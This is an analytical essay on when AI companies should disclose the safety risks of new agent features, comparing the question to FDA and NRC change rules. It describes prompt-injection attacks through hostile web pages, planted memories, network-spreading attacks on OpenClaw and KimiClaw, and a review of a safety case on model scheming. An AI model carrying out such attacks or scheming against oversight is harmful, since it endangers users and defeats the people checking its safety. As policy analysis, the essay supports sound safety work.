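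Since late 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what their effects might be. It can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Similarly, an AI company could describe in January a browser it plans to launch in March, including the browser's permissions and the attack rate it must stay below. At launch, the company would publish only the results. The risk is that the plan is too vague. Approval for "new agentic features" would cover almost anything, including an unattended mode that approval for one browser with stated permissions would exclude.

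### More than a minimal increase in risk

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. The operator can change the plant without permission unless the change meets one of eight criteria in the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. The first criterion in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the regulation, is "more than a minimal increase in the frequency of occurrence" of an accident already analysed. Other criteria cover worse consequences, equipment failures, a different type of accident, and a change in the method of analysis.

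The definitions fit deployment features well. A "change" includes a removal, and the procedures include "assumed operator actions and response times". If a company's safety assessment assumes that a person will approve each payment, feature B, the unattended mode, counts as a change because it removes an assumed operator action.

The rule used to require approval whenever the probability of an accident "may be increased". In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that a strict reading of those words had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits, and it began to allow minimal increases without approval. For radiation doses, it defined "minimal" as at most 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit, with a lower ceiling for some accidents.

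Suppose control room staff would receive a calculated dose of 4 rem in an accident, and the limit is 5 rem. The operator can raise the calculated dose by only 0.1 rem without approval, so a change that raises it to 4.5 rem needs approval even though it stays below the limit. At a plant where the calculated dose was 1 rem, the allowance would be 0.4 rem.

The criterion about methods of analysis prevents an operator from switching to a more favourable calculation and then using the result to justify a change. AI companies could do something similar whenever they replace a benchmark. A company that tests its January product against strong attacks and its May product against weak ones could report a falling attack success rate while the risk rises.

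This test depends on a reasonable estimate of the original risk. Nuclear operators have detailed models of how accidents develop, and Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to let them use estimates such as the frequency of core damage in these reviews. AI companies have no comparable figure for how often agents encounter hostile content. The NRC also accepts that a change need not count as an increase in risk if the uncertainties are too large to conclude that the risk has changed. Because the uncertainties are usually large for AI products, that principle could exempt nearly every change from disclosure.

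### A measured capability gain

A capability test requires disclosure when the system's score on a named evaluation rises by a stated amount above the last documented result. Google's framework applies a looser version of this test to new model versions. The test is attractive because outsiders who know the evaluation, the threshold and the budget can check whether disclosure is due.

Chance can hide a real gain or produce a false one. If a system solves 40 of 100 tasks and the company then tests it with a new scaffold on another 100, the score has to rise by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 tasks in each test, a rise of about 4 points is enough. Using the same tasks in both tests usually reduces the noise further.

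A company shouldn't automatically dismiss a smaller gain, though. In 2011, the drugmaker Matrixx argued before the Supreme Court that reports of its cold remedy causing people to lose their sense of smell could be material only if they were statistically significant. The Court rejected this as a general requirement, as WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* explains. Similarly, a six-point rise on a test of biological weapons skills might deserve attention before anyone can rule out chance.

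The choice of evaluation can also hide gains. A system that already scores 95% on a test can't improve by ten points, however much a new scaffold helps it on harder tasks. Even a perfect capability test would miss feature B, which adds no capability.

### An undermined safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety case could stay largely settled until the next design change or certification. An AI system's risks can shift with its scaffolding or deployment context, so they want developers to link a safety case's claims to ongoing measurements. Researchers call the result a dynamic safety case.

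Disclosure is due when an assumption behind the earlier risk judgement no longer holds. OpenAI's frameworks and the EU Code contain versions of this test.

Writing down the argument that a system is safe makes failed assumptions easier to spot. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a safeguard that stops working. Readers can then trace which claims relied on it and how overall safety changes. The paper leaves open when developers should update the safety case.

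*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) offers a more detailed procedure. The company records the exact configuration in which it gathered each piece of evidence, including the tools, permissions and memory. It also records how critically the evidence depends on each component. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change to one requires a retest, and a major change to a peripheral component requires only a review. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported "reverts to Unresolved".

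Srivastava's invented example is a customer-service agent that issues refunds. A major model update invalidates the evidence that a separate server blocks oversized refunds, but not the results of a drill that measures how quickly problems are detected. The company can therefore repeat some tests and keep the results of others. Srivastava has not yet tested the procedure on a real system.

The biggest weakness of this test is that a company may not write down the assumption that matters, either because it overlooks it or because it wants to avoid a later duty. Srivastava partly deals with this by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if the evidence lists no dependencies. That discourages companies from leaving the list blank but doesn't help when the list omits one crucial item.

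*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. It recommends that reviewers ask how long such a safety case stays valid, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A case may stop being valid because developers are actively trying to add some of the abilities that would undermine it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers. If that record were published, customers could use it to recognise a change it doesn't cover.

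An assumption can also fail when the company launches nothing, for instance because attackers find a better method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggests tracking the assumptions behind risk estimates against incident reports and threat intelligence. It warns that updating only on a calendar schedule can mean too few updates during rapid change and wasted effort when little has changed.

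### A fixed list of features

The alternative to a general test is to name the changes that always trigger disclosure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has a list of this kind for AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots. It includes changes in tools, new interaction modes and new policies on what the system may do. Developers would analyse the impact of each safety-relevant change, then decide how much testing to repeat.

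A list of material changes for software agents might include giving a model access to logged-in accounts, removing the approval step before consequential actions, turning memory on by default, and running more than ten copies of a model at once. A product manager could check a launch against the list in minutes. Outsiders could often do the same, because many of these changes are visible in the product.

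*Safety cases for frontier AI* finds that specific rules are easier to scrutinise and enforce consistently than safety cases, but can become outdated or leave loopholes. For example, if the limit were ten copies, a developer could avoid the rule by releasing a product with nine. The list would also cover harmless features, such as an agent that can log in to a to-do app and change nothing else.

Before *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), some lower U.S. courts treated merger talks as immaterial until the companies agreed on the deal's price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in favor of a general standard, although the rule would have been easier to apply. But American securities law also uses a list. Public companies must report certain events, such as bankruptcy or a change of auditor, usually within four business days. The list handles familiar events, and the general standard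 covers omissions that nobody anticipated.

### A worked example: removing approval prompts

Feature B shows that the tests can give very different results for the same launch. To use invented numbers, suppose people run a million browser sessions a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, encounter hostile content. In 1% of those sessions the model attempts the harmful action, for a total of ten attempts a day. If approval prompts stop nine of the ten, one attack succeeds each day, and if the company removes the prompts, all ten do. Expected harm is then ten times as large, even though the model is no more capable.

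The table varies the share of attempts that the prompts stop. For the minimal-increase test, it uses the NRC's 10% rule for radiation doses and assumes the company has set a limit of 20 successful attacks a day. The last column assumes the company's previous safety document relied on the prompts.

| Share stopped by prompts | Successful attacks a day, before and after | Important to users? | Could significantly affect safety? | More than a minimal increase? | Capability gain? | Safety argument undermined? |
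|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, then 10 | Probably not | No | No | No | Yes |
| 10% | 9, then 10 | Probably not | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| 50% | 5, then 10 | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | 1, then 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 99% | 0.1, then 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The capability test never triggers disclosure, and a fixed list that names the removal of approvals always does. The minimal-increase test triggers disclosure when the prompts stop more than about 11% of attempts. Testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so feature B would just exceed that threshold.

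In the 0% row, removing the prompts changes nothing, so disclosure seems unnecessary unless the previous document presented the prompts as a safeguard. In that case, the document was already wrong, and customers would want to know. The company should have corrected it as soon as it learned that the prompts didn't work.

The result of the importance test depends on who is making the decision. In the 90% row, the risk in one session rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, which many people would ignore. For someone who runs ten sessions a week, the annual risk would rise from 0.05% to about 0.5%. An employer with 10,000 such users should expect about 52 successful attacks a year instead of five, and would almost certainly consider that important.

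The least certain number in the example is how often sessions encounter hostile content. If the true figure were 0.01%, every daily total would fall by a factor of ten, but removing the prompts would still increase successful attacks tenfold. If prompts stop a share *s* of attempts, removing them multiplies successful attacks by 1/(1 − *s*), however many attempts there are. A company can therefore estimate the relative increase by testing the prompts, without knowing the total. It still needs a rough idea of the total, because a tenfold increase in a negligible risk may not be worth reporting.

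### The browser, memory and the orchestrator

The same tests give the following results for the other three features.

| Test | A: logged-in browser | C: memory | D: orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to a decision-maker | Yes | Probably, because of privacy | Yes for regulators and possible victims, less clearly for customers |
| Effect on safety | Yes | Possibly | Probably |
| More than a minimal increase | Yes, as a new type of accident | Probably, as a failure with a new result | Hard to estimate |
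| Capability gain | Mainly on web tasks | Unlikely | Yes, if testers use a realistic budget |
| Undermined safety argument | Yes, unless the earlier document covered a browser | Yes, if earlier tests began with empty memory | Yes, if earlier tests used a weaker scaffold or smaller budget |

Before it had a browser, the system couldn't send a user's email to a stranger, so the frequency of that accident was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The nuclear rule avoids this problem with a separate criterion for accidents of a different type, and any AI version would need one too.

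Whether adding memory appears to be a material change depends on what a company counts. Suppose ten attacks succeed each day with or without memory, but with memory, two of them also plant instructions that each affect the next 40 sessions. A company that counted only successful attacks would find no increase, even though the attacks now affect 80 additional sessions. The effect on safety is harder to judge for subtler problems, such as a system becoming more agreeable, because each instance may do little harm.

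The orchestrator is the strongest argument for a capability test, but the probability and size of the harm are difficult to combine. In the worked example, removing approvals adds nine successful attacks a day. If each is a $500 theft, the extra loss is about $1.6 million a year. An orchestrator that raised the annual chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by one in 5,000 would add $2 million a year. The two expected losses are similar, but the company could eventually measure the thefts from its records, while it would have to infer the change in the chance of a cyberattack from capability tests and judgement.

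### Small changes that add up

A company can make a large change through small steps that each fall below the threshold. Nuclear operators must judge a change against the plant as it is now, including earlier modifications, rather than the plant as first licensed. This keeps the analysis accurate, but the baseline moves with each modification.

If the true number of successful attacks is one a day, against the earlier limit of 20, the first change can add 1.9, or 10% of the remaining gap. Each later change can add 10% of the gap that is left. The number could reach 8.8 a day after five changes and 13.4 after ten, without any single change exceeding its allowance.

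The FDA uses a more stable baseline. According to the regulatory consultancy RegDesk, manufacturers compare a modified device with the one originally authorised, not only with the version before the latest change. If the AI company compared each change with its last published document, the second of those steps would trigger disclosure, because the total increase of 3.6 exceeds the original allowance of 1.9.

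Adding up separate estimates can still miss interactions, such as between a browser and memory, so a company needs to test the combined system even if it documented each feature at launch. Srivastava's procedure doesn't model how small patches accumulate, and Srivastava recommends that organisations set their own limit on cumulative change. For an AI product, the limit could be a number of updates or months, after which the company retests the whole system, however minor each change seemed.

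### Changes to safeguards

Companies often remove one safeguard and add another in the same release. Suppose the company in the example removes approval prompts but adds a filter that also stops nine in ten harmful actions. One attack still succeeds each day, so the total risk appears unchanged. When the NRC revised its rule, it was concerned that operators could similarly use an improvement in one place to hide a problem in another.

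User approval and the filter can also fail differently. A tired user may approve a dangerous payment, which affects only one account. An attacker who learns how to bypass the filter may be able to use the same method against every account on the same day. The average number of successful attacks could therefore stay at one while the number on the worst day rose sharply. Comparing averages would not detect this change, but a criterion that covers failures with new consequences could.

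The undermined-argument test is useful here because the earlier evidence was about people, and the new safeguard is a software filter. The company needs evidence that the filter works before it can keep making the same safety claim. If the filter stops 95% of harmful actions, the update would be good news and could be short.

A company need not publish a new document every time it adjusts a filter. Under Srivastava's procedure, even a patch to a critical component requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, but the company retests only after a larger change. A company could apply this procedure to its filters and publish when the retest changes a figure that customers rely on.

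### Limited previews

Suppose the company first offers the unattended browser as a limited preview, with 10,000 sessions a day instead of a million. At the same rates, attackers would succeed once every ten days. That is far below the limit of 20 a day, so a test based on total harm wouldn't trigger disclosure. But the risk in each session is the same as in a full release, so preview participants have as much reason to want the information as later customers.

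Srivastava makes a similar point about the refund agent, which handles 5% of customer requests in a 30-day pilot. The small share limits only the scale of any harm. Controls outside the model protect each customer by blocking oversized refunds and access to other people's accounts.

The nuclear rule also requires operators to evaluate a test or experiment before running it if it would take equipment outside the conditions already analysed, even if the test involves only one component.

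Previews produce evidence that a company can't get in the laboratory, but a month without reported attacks is only weak evidence of safety. In this example, about three attacks should succeed during the 30-day preview. If users notice only a third of successful attacks, there is roughly a 37% chance that the company will hear of none. Deliberate attacks provide better evidence, although testers need many of them. In Srivastava's example, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6% even after 60 attempts with no failures. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 1% would take nearly 370 attempts without a failure.

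The hardest practical problem is deciding when a preview has ended, because a company can expand access from 1,000 users to a million over several months without announcing a launch. A rule that allows less disclosure for previews would therefore need to limit their size and duration.

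## The case for and against disclosure triggered by features

A materiality test is only useful if feature launches should trigger disclosure in the first place. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. Safety disclosure should let outsiders judge the risk of the products people use.
2. That risk depends on the whole system, including its tools, memory and permissions.
3. Some new features change the risk materially.
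4. The document that the company published with the model doesn't already cover those features.
5. The value of disclosing them exceeds the cost.

If all five premises are true, companies should disclose the risks of such features at launch. Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

### What disclosure is for

Microsoft disputed the first premise while the EU was drafting its Code of Practice. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the Code should not make model developers carry out, require or report evaluations of whole systems, because the AI Act already regulates systems elsewhere. The German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent this paper to the German government in April 2025,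 two months after sending a similar one on the second draft.

One argument against feature triggers is that a model's developer should describe the model, and whoever builds a product with it should be responsible for the rest. That is reasonable when they are different companies, since a developer can't foresee every product. It is less convincing when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent. The AI Act's rules for systems also apply mainly to high-risk uses, which exclude most general-purpose agents. If disclosure covered only the model, often nobody would have to tell customers about features such as an agent's browser.

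Outsiders may also be unable to use the documents that companies already publish. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the company was serving the model it had tested. Only two published a full list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to.

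This weakness is a reason to improve disclosure rather than abandon it. But a document about a feature would have the same weakness unless it identified the exact configuration the company tested, the date, and the products that use it.

### Whether risk depends on the whole system

OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people can run on their own computers with models from several companies, allows a direct test of the second premise. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five related products on 205 attack scenarios. The study ran one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, both in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a hosted service that Moonshot built on OpenClaw.

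One group of scenarios tested attacks meant to make the agent spread from one computer to others on the same network. These attacks succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw. The percentages match one and eight successes out of 12, so the sample was probably small, but chance alone would produce such a large gap only about once in 100 tries. Wang and colleagues think the likely causes are KimiClaw's deeper tool use, greater persistence over many steps and more permissive settings, but the comparison can't show which mattered most.

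The model mattered too. Inside OpenClaw, attempts to steal data succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4 Mini. The argument for feature disclosure therefore needs only Cullen O'Keefe's position that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, not the broader claim that safety isn't a property of models.

Microsoft's paper on the third draft partly supports the premise. In it, Microsoft asked the EU to stop requiring developers to examine harmful manipulation, arguing that manipulation depends heavily on how a company deploys a model and often comes with features that make a product easier to use. If that is right, the launch of a memory feature is a good time to look for manipulation. The final Code kept manipulation on its list of risks to examine.

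The third premise is the easiest to accept because it requires only that some features matter. In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, the less restricted mode of OpenAI's Codex more than tripled the success rate of attacks. But many updates have no measurable effect, so the premise supports a rule with a threshold rather than one that covers every update.

### Whether release testing already covers later features

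The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. Good testers already give a model the best scaffolds and tools they can find, because they know customers and attackers will do the same. If the January document describes what the model can do under those conditions, adding a browser in March or an orchestrator in July should not enable anything the document didn't cover.

This is largely right for deliberate misuse. Suppose a company tests its model in January with a strong orchestrator, finds that it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and chooses safeguards suited to a system that capable. In July it sells an orchestrator that solves 55%. The company has already prepared for something more capable, so it needs only a quick check that the safeguards still work. If the July orchestrator solved 70%, the company would have based its safeguards on too low a figure.

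The objection therefore holds only if the January testers used a scaffold and a computing budget at least as good as those customers will have. Readers can check this only if the document describes both. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that an assessment can clear a model only "under a fixed set of conditions", so the company should state its assumptions about scaffolding and safeguards and test again if they change.

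Mowshowitz also complains that companies have released models after very short testing periods. A team with a few days is unlikely to find the best scaffold. AISI spent two weeks on the improvement described earlier.

Thorough release testing helps much less with hostile content. Unlike capability testers, who look for the most a model can do, security testers look for the weakest point in a particular product. A company can measure how often attacks succeed against the model in a laboratory browser in January, but the browser it ships in March may have different permissions, filters and confirmation prompts. The KimiClaw results suggest that such differences can matter a great deal. Attackers will also have had two more months to find new methods.

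Dangerous-capability tests partly cover the unattended mode. They usually run without a person approving each step, so they show what the model can do alone, but they don't show how much harm approval prompts prevent in ordinary use. The company could measure this in January by testing the product with and without the prompts. Publishing both results would cover much of feature B in advance, but the company would have to know in January that it might launch such a mode in May.

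Memory is harder to test in advance because it is empty on launch day. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help improve themselves, recommends testing each update in the configuration the developer will deploy, including retained memory, tool policies and workflows. Testers can fill the memory with invented histories to imitate six months of use. This should reveal some problems, but real histories are more varied, and some will contain material planted by attackers. The company would need to test again after people had used the feature for a while.

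No one can test a model with a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, so a company can only leave a safety buffer of uncertain size.

A company that tests thoroughly has a good case for publishing little about an orchestrator it adds later. The case is much weaker for browsers, unattended modes and memory, unless the company tested nearly the same feature and published the results. Few companies seem to do this. The University of Cambridge reports that 13 agents in the AI Agent Index had "frontier levels" of autonomy, but only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model may get false assurance.

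### Whether anyone would read the reports

The remaining objections are to the fifth premise, that disclosure is worth the effort. A large company may change its products every day, and reports on every change would be useless if nobody read them.

Industry groups raised a similar concern about the EU Code. Microsoft's paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argues that compulsory reviews every six months would divert safety staff to "producing redundant documentation". In an open letter covered by Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, 12 digital associations called the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome.

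Suppose a company makes 300 product changes a year and six of them matter for safety. If it had to report all 300, only 2% of the reports would be important. It could instead check each change against a short list of questions and report only the changes that are flagged. If this check flagged 90% of the important changes and 5% of the others, the company would publish about 20 reports a year, five or six of them important. It would also miss an important change about once every 20 months, so outsiders would need another way to learn about those changes.

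The amount of work required can also depend on the change. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests a few targeted tests after a minor change and a new evaluation of the whole system after a change to its physical authority or core behaviour. The developer has to recheck only the safety claims that the change affects. A software company could similarly run a few tests for a new button and a full evaluation for an unattended mode.

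Microsoft proposed replacing the six-monthly reviews with updates after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". This trigger is also based on events, but Microsoft wanted it to apply only to the model. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which events should trigger updates.

A report can be useful even if few customers read it, because security researchers, journalists and corporate buyers can pass on what matters. When Anthropic disclosed that a hidden safeguard would worsen some of Claude's answers, a small group of researchers objected, and the company changed the product for everyone in response.

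### The burden on small firms

ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked the drafters of the EU Code for measures proportionate to small and medium-sized companies, and for ready-made templates for documentation and risk assessment. Its concern is reasonable, because testing a feature takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one. If a ten-person firm launches four important features a year and spends two person-weeks testing each, it uses about 1.5% of its staff time, compared with about 0.015% for the same work at a 1,000-person company.

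Templates would make disclosures easier to write. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want "agent cards", similar to nutrition labels. Each card would list the tools and other systems that an agent interacts with, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has access only to what it needs. A small firm should know most of this already and could complete a card in a day, though the testing would take longer.

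An exemption should depend on how many people use a product and what it can access. Basing it only on the number of employees would be a mistake, because a small team can build a very popular agent. OpenClaw began as the project of one programmer, Peter Steinberger. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026. Under an exemption based on use and access, a start-up with 500 customers and an agent that only reads public web pages could publish a card and skip the other requirements.

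### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Criminals may use a published attack rate to choose which product to attack. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated sexual images of children, describes this problem for model cards. A card that lists a model's child-safety measures helps responsible users find well-protected models, but offenders can also use such cards to find unprotected ones. Microsoft's paper on the second draft also warned that overly detailed documentation could create "information hazards".

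Staufer and colleagues considered the same risk before publishing the AI Agent Index and decided that the benefits were probably greater, partly because the Index used only information that was already public. That reason doesn't apply to a company publishing its own test results, which were not public before.

The company can still separate information that customers need from information that mainly helps attackers. Customers need to know what the browser can access, how often attacks succeed, and which settings reduce the risk. An attacker would benefit more from the exact text of a successful attack. OpenAI withheld such details from its system card for ChatGPT agent but published how often the agent resisted attacks.

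If the company finds a serious flaw, it can fix the flaw before describing it. Security researchers have worked this way for decades. *Patch the Planet* describes OpenAI's programme to improve the security of open-source software, in which engineers review suspected flaws, help the software's maintainers fix them, and coordinate when to make them public.

Publishing only the rate at which attacks succeed still gives attackers some help, especially if one product's rate is much higher than its competitors'. But criminals can often get the same information by trying a few attacks on each product, while most customers have neither the skill nor the time to do so. Secrecy is easier to justify when a weakness is hard to find and the company can't fix it quickly. In that case, the company should probably delay the launch as well as the disclosure.

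*Position* also notes that writing a card makes developers stop and examine their safeguards but doesn't prevent them from releasing a model that has none. A disclosure rule for features would have the same limit. A company could report a high attack rate and launch the browser anyway, so the rule would work only if customers, journalists or regulators reacted.

### Whether companies would hide or split features

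If only a launch triggers disclosure, a company can avoid disclosing by not announcing a launch. It could release a browser to 1% of users at a time, add memory in several small updates, or call an unattended mode an "improvement to approvals". Product teams often work this way for ordinary commercial reasons, so a company could avoid disclosure without acting in bad faith.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without a corresponding public disclosure. An undisclosed change to a safety filter would count, even if the model's weights stayed the same. They propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or re-evaluation: gains in capability, shifts in behaviour, and changes to components. The behavioural trigger should make silent updates harder to hide, because outsiders can sometimes detect these shifts by sending a product the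 same questions every week.

Outside monitoring depends on the company allowing it. Six of the nine companies in the study had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned some competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who run benchmarks in the public interest. That protection would help most with detecting changes in how a model answers. A weaker filter on payments would be harder to detect, because outsiders would have to attack the product to find it.

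Requiring a company to compare each change with its last published document makes it easier to deal with features split into small updates. The company could still choose a favourable comparison or not test at all, so the rule also needs a penalty for missing a change the company should have noticed.

### Third-party scaffolds and OpenClaw

Anyone with access to a model can build a scaffold around it, so it is less clear how much risk a company's own launch adds. By early 2026, people could connect models from several companies to OpenClaw and get an agent with a browser, memory and access to their email. If a model's developer launched a similar product in May, critics of feature disclosure could reasonably say that the risk already existed.

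The objection is fairly strong for deliberate misuse. A skilled criminal who wants an unattended hacking agent won't wait for an official one. If a free scaffold works as well as the company's new product, the launch won't help them much. A less skilled criminal might still benefit, because the official version is probably easier to set up and more reliable.

The objection is much weaker for accidents and prompt injection, where the total harm depends on how many people use the product. Suppose 200,000 people run a model in a third-party scaffold, and the company gives 100 million customers a version in which attacks succeed a tenth as often. If both groups use their agents equally and meet hostile content at the same rate, the official product will have 50 times as many successful attacks. It will also reach people who would never have installed OpenClaw and who may assume a large company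 has made the feature safe.

The company also can't assume that its own version is safer. Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2.5 and built KimiClaw, but attacks that spread across a network succeeded eight times as often in KimiClaw as in OpenClaw. Customers couldn't have learned this from a document about the model or from tests of the model in OpenClaw.

OpenClaw also shows how much risk can come from a scaffold that no model developer controls. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* covers 470 security advisories, or public notices about flaws in the software. It also found that researchers began looking for flaws before the project had a mature process for handling them. Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons that anyone can write. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and Liu, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at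 least one vulnerability, and an Oasis Security report that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on a user's computer during ordinary browsing.

The developer of the underlying model could not have documented most of these flaws, because it didn't write the software or choose the add-ons. Having each party disclose what it controls and can test would make more sense. OpenClaw's maintainers can describe its default permissions, how it stores memories and which flaws they have fixed. The model's developer can report how well the model resists hostile instructions and how capable it becomes in popular scaffolds, including OpenClaw.

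The model's developer should also act if someone else's scaffold makes its model much more dangerous. If OpenClaw's maintainers released an orchestrator that doubled the model's score on hacking tasks, they might not have the expertise or computing budget to run those tests, but the developer would. The developer might also be able to limit the danger by changing its own safeguards, which OpenClaw's maintainers couldn't do.

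This division is hardest to apply to tools that businesses use to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. No document from OpenAI or HubSpot can fully describe the finished agent, so the customer would have to write its own agent card. The card would help the customer's staff, but the public would rarely see it.

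Model developers and scaffold makers can also be hard to separate. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reports that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support. Supporting an open-source project shouldn't make OpenAI responsible for every add-on. But if OpenAI built OpenClaw into ChatGPT, it would be selling the complete system and should document it like any other product.

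OpenClaw's later history suggests that a volunteer project can disclose a lot if it has help. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited the software through OpenAI's programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity. In some cases, limits on what an agent could do did not carry over from one step of a task to the next. The audit also showed that a long-running agent must check its permissions repeatedly so that it stops using access its owner has withdrawn. This matters for feature B because a person who leaves an agent running overnight may not notice that it is still using withdrawn access.

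The maintainers described the audit in September, after fixing the flaws they could. The audit was a useful disclosure, but it came about ten months after the software's first release.

### Alternatives to a report at launch

Companies could disclose the risks of new features without writing a full report for each launch. The table compares the main alternatives, using the timings in the EU Code and Anthropic's policy where they apply.

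| Method | What it catches best | When people learn of a risk | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short addendum to an earlier card | Risks that the company can test before launch | Launch day | Risks that nobody thought to test |
| Public change log | Changes to tools, permissions, defaults and safeguards | Launch day, if the company updates it promptly | How much the risk changed |
| Confidential notice to a regulator | Severe risks and details that could help attackers | Within about a week of the company approving the report, for the regulator only | Anything that customers need to know |
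| Periodic public report | Gradual changes and combinations of features | Up to six months after launch | Harm to early users |
| Incident report | Harms that the company didn't foresee | Days after the company identifies a serious incident, usually for the regulator only | Gradual harms, and incidents that nobody traces to the feature |

A short addendum is the closest substitute for a full report. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers who keep changing a system should compare each new configuration with the previous one in their safety claims, and date the evidence so that others can trace it to a version. For the unattended mode, a company could state on two pages which approvals it removed, what replaced them, and how often attacks succeeded before and after. It should also say what it didn't retest. But an addendum repeats any mistakes in the original card, and a series of ten would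 be hard to follow.

A change log takes even less work. An entry might record only that on 12 May the company removed approval prompts for purchases under $50. A customer couldn't judge the risk from that entry but would know to check the settings. If fraud rose in late May, investigators would know to examine that change. A log would be most useful for the many small changes that don't justify an addendum, including those that a company wrongly judges unimportant when it first checks them.

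Confidential notice to a regulator suits information that is dangerous to publish, such as a serious flaw the company hasn't fixed. It also lets the regulator compare companies and ask for more tests. But the regulator needs enough skilled staff to read the notices, and customers get no benefit until it acts. For an ordinary browser feature, where users bear most of the risk and can reduce it by changing their settings, a confidential notice is a poor substitute for a public one.

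Periodic reports can cover things that no launch would reveal, such as better attacks or the combined effect of several features. But they can leave early users uninformed for months.

Companies can also replace a trigger with a schedule without making it clear that the trigger is gone. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks, describes a developer that announced a new schedule for Risk Reports without mentioning that it had removed the old trigger, which was based on effective compute. The details match Anthropic's 2026 policy.

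Incident reporting is the only one of these methods that reliably adds information about harms nobody expected. It works faster when more people use the feature. Suppose a browser causes serious harm once every five million sessions. With a million sessions a day, the first serious incident should occur after about five days. In a preview with 10,000 sessions a day, it would take about 500 days.

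Reports of near misses would speed this up. If 20 near misses occur for every serious incident, the first near miss should appear after about 25 days of the preview. In its paper on the third draft, Microsoft asked the EU to drop near-miss reporting because its scope was unclear and went beyond the AI Act. The drafters could have answered part of that criticism by defining a near miss precisely, for example as any case in which an agent attempted an unauthorised payment and only the bank stopped it. In the final Code, a near miss can be a reason to update a model's risk report.

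Disclosing only after incidents means some users are harmed first. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, told the University of Cambridge that without proper disclosure, "vulnerabilities may only come to light when they are exploited". Incident reports are also poor at catching the harms expected from memory. A person whose chatbot gradually becomes more agreeable may never report anything, and someone who loses money because of a planted memory may not connect the loss to a web page the system read months earlier.
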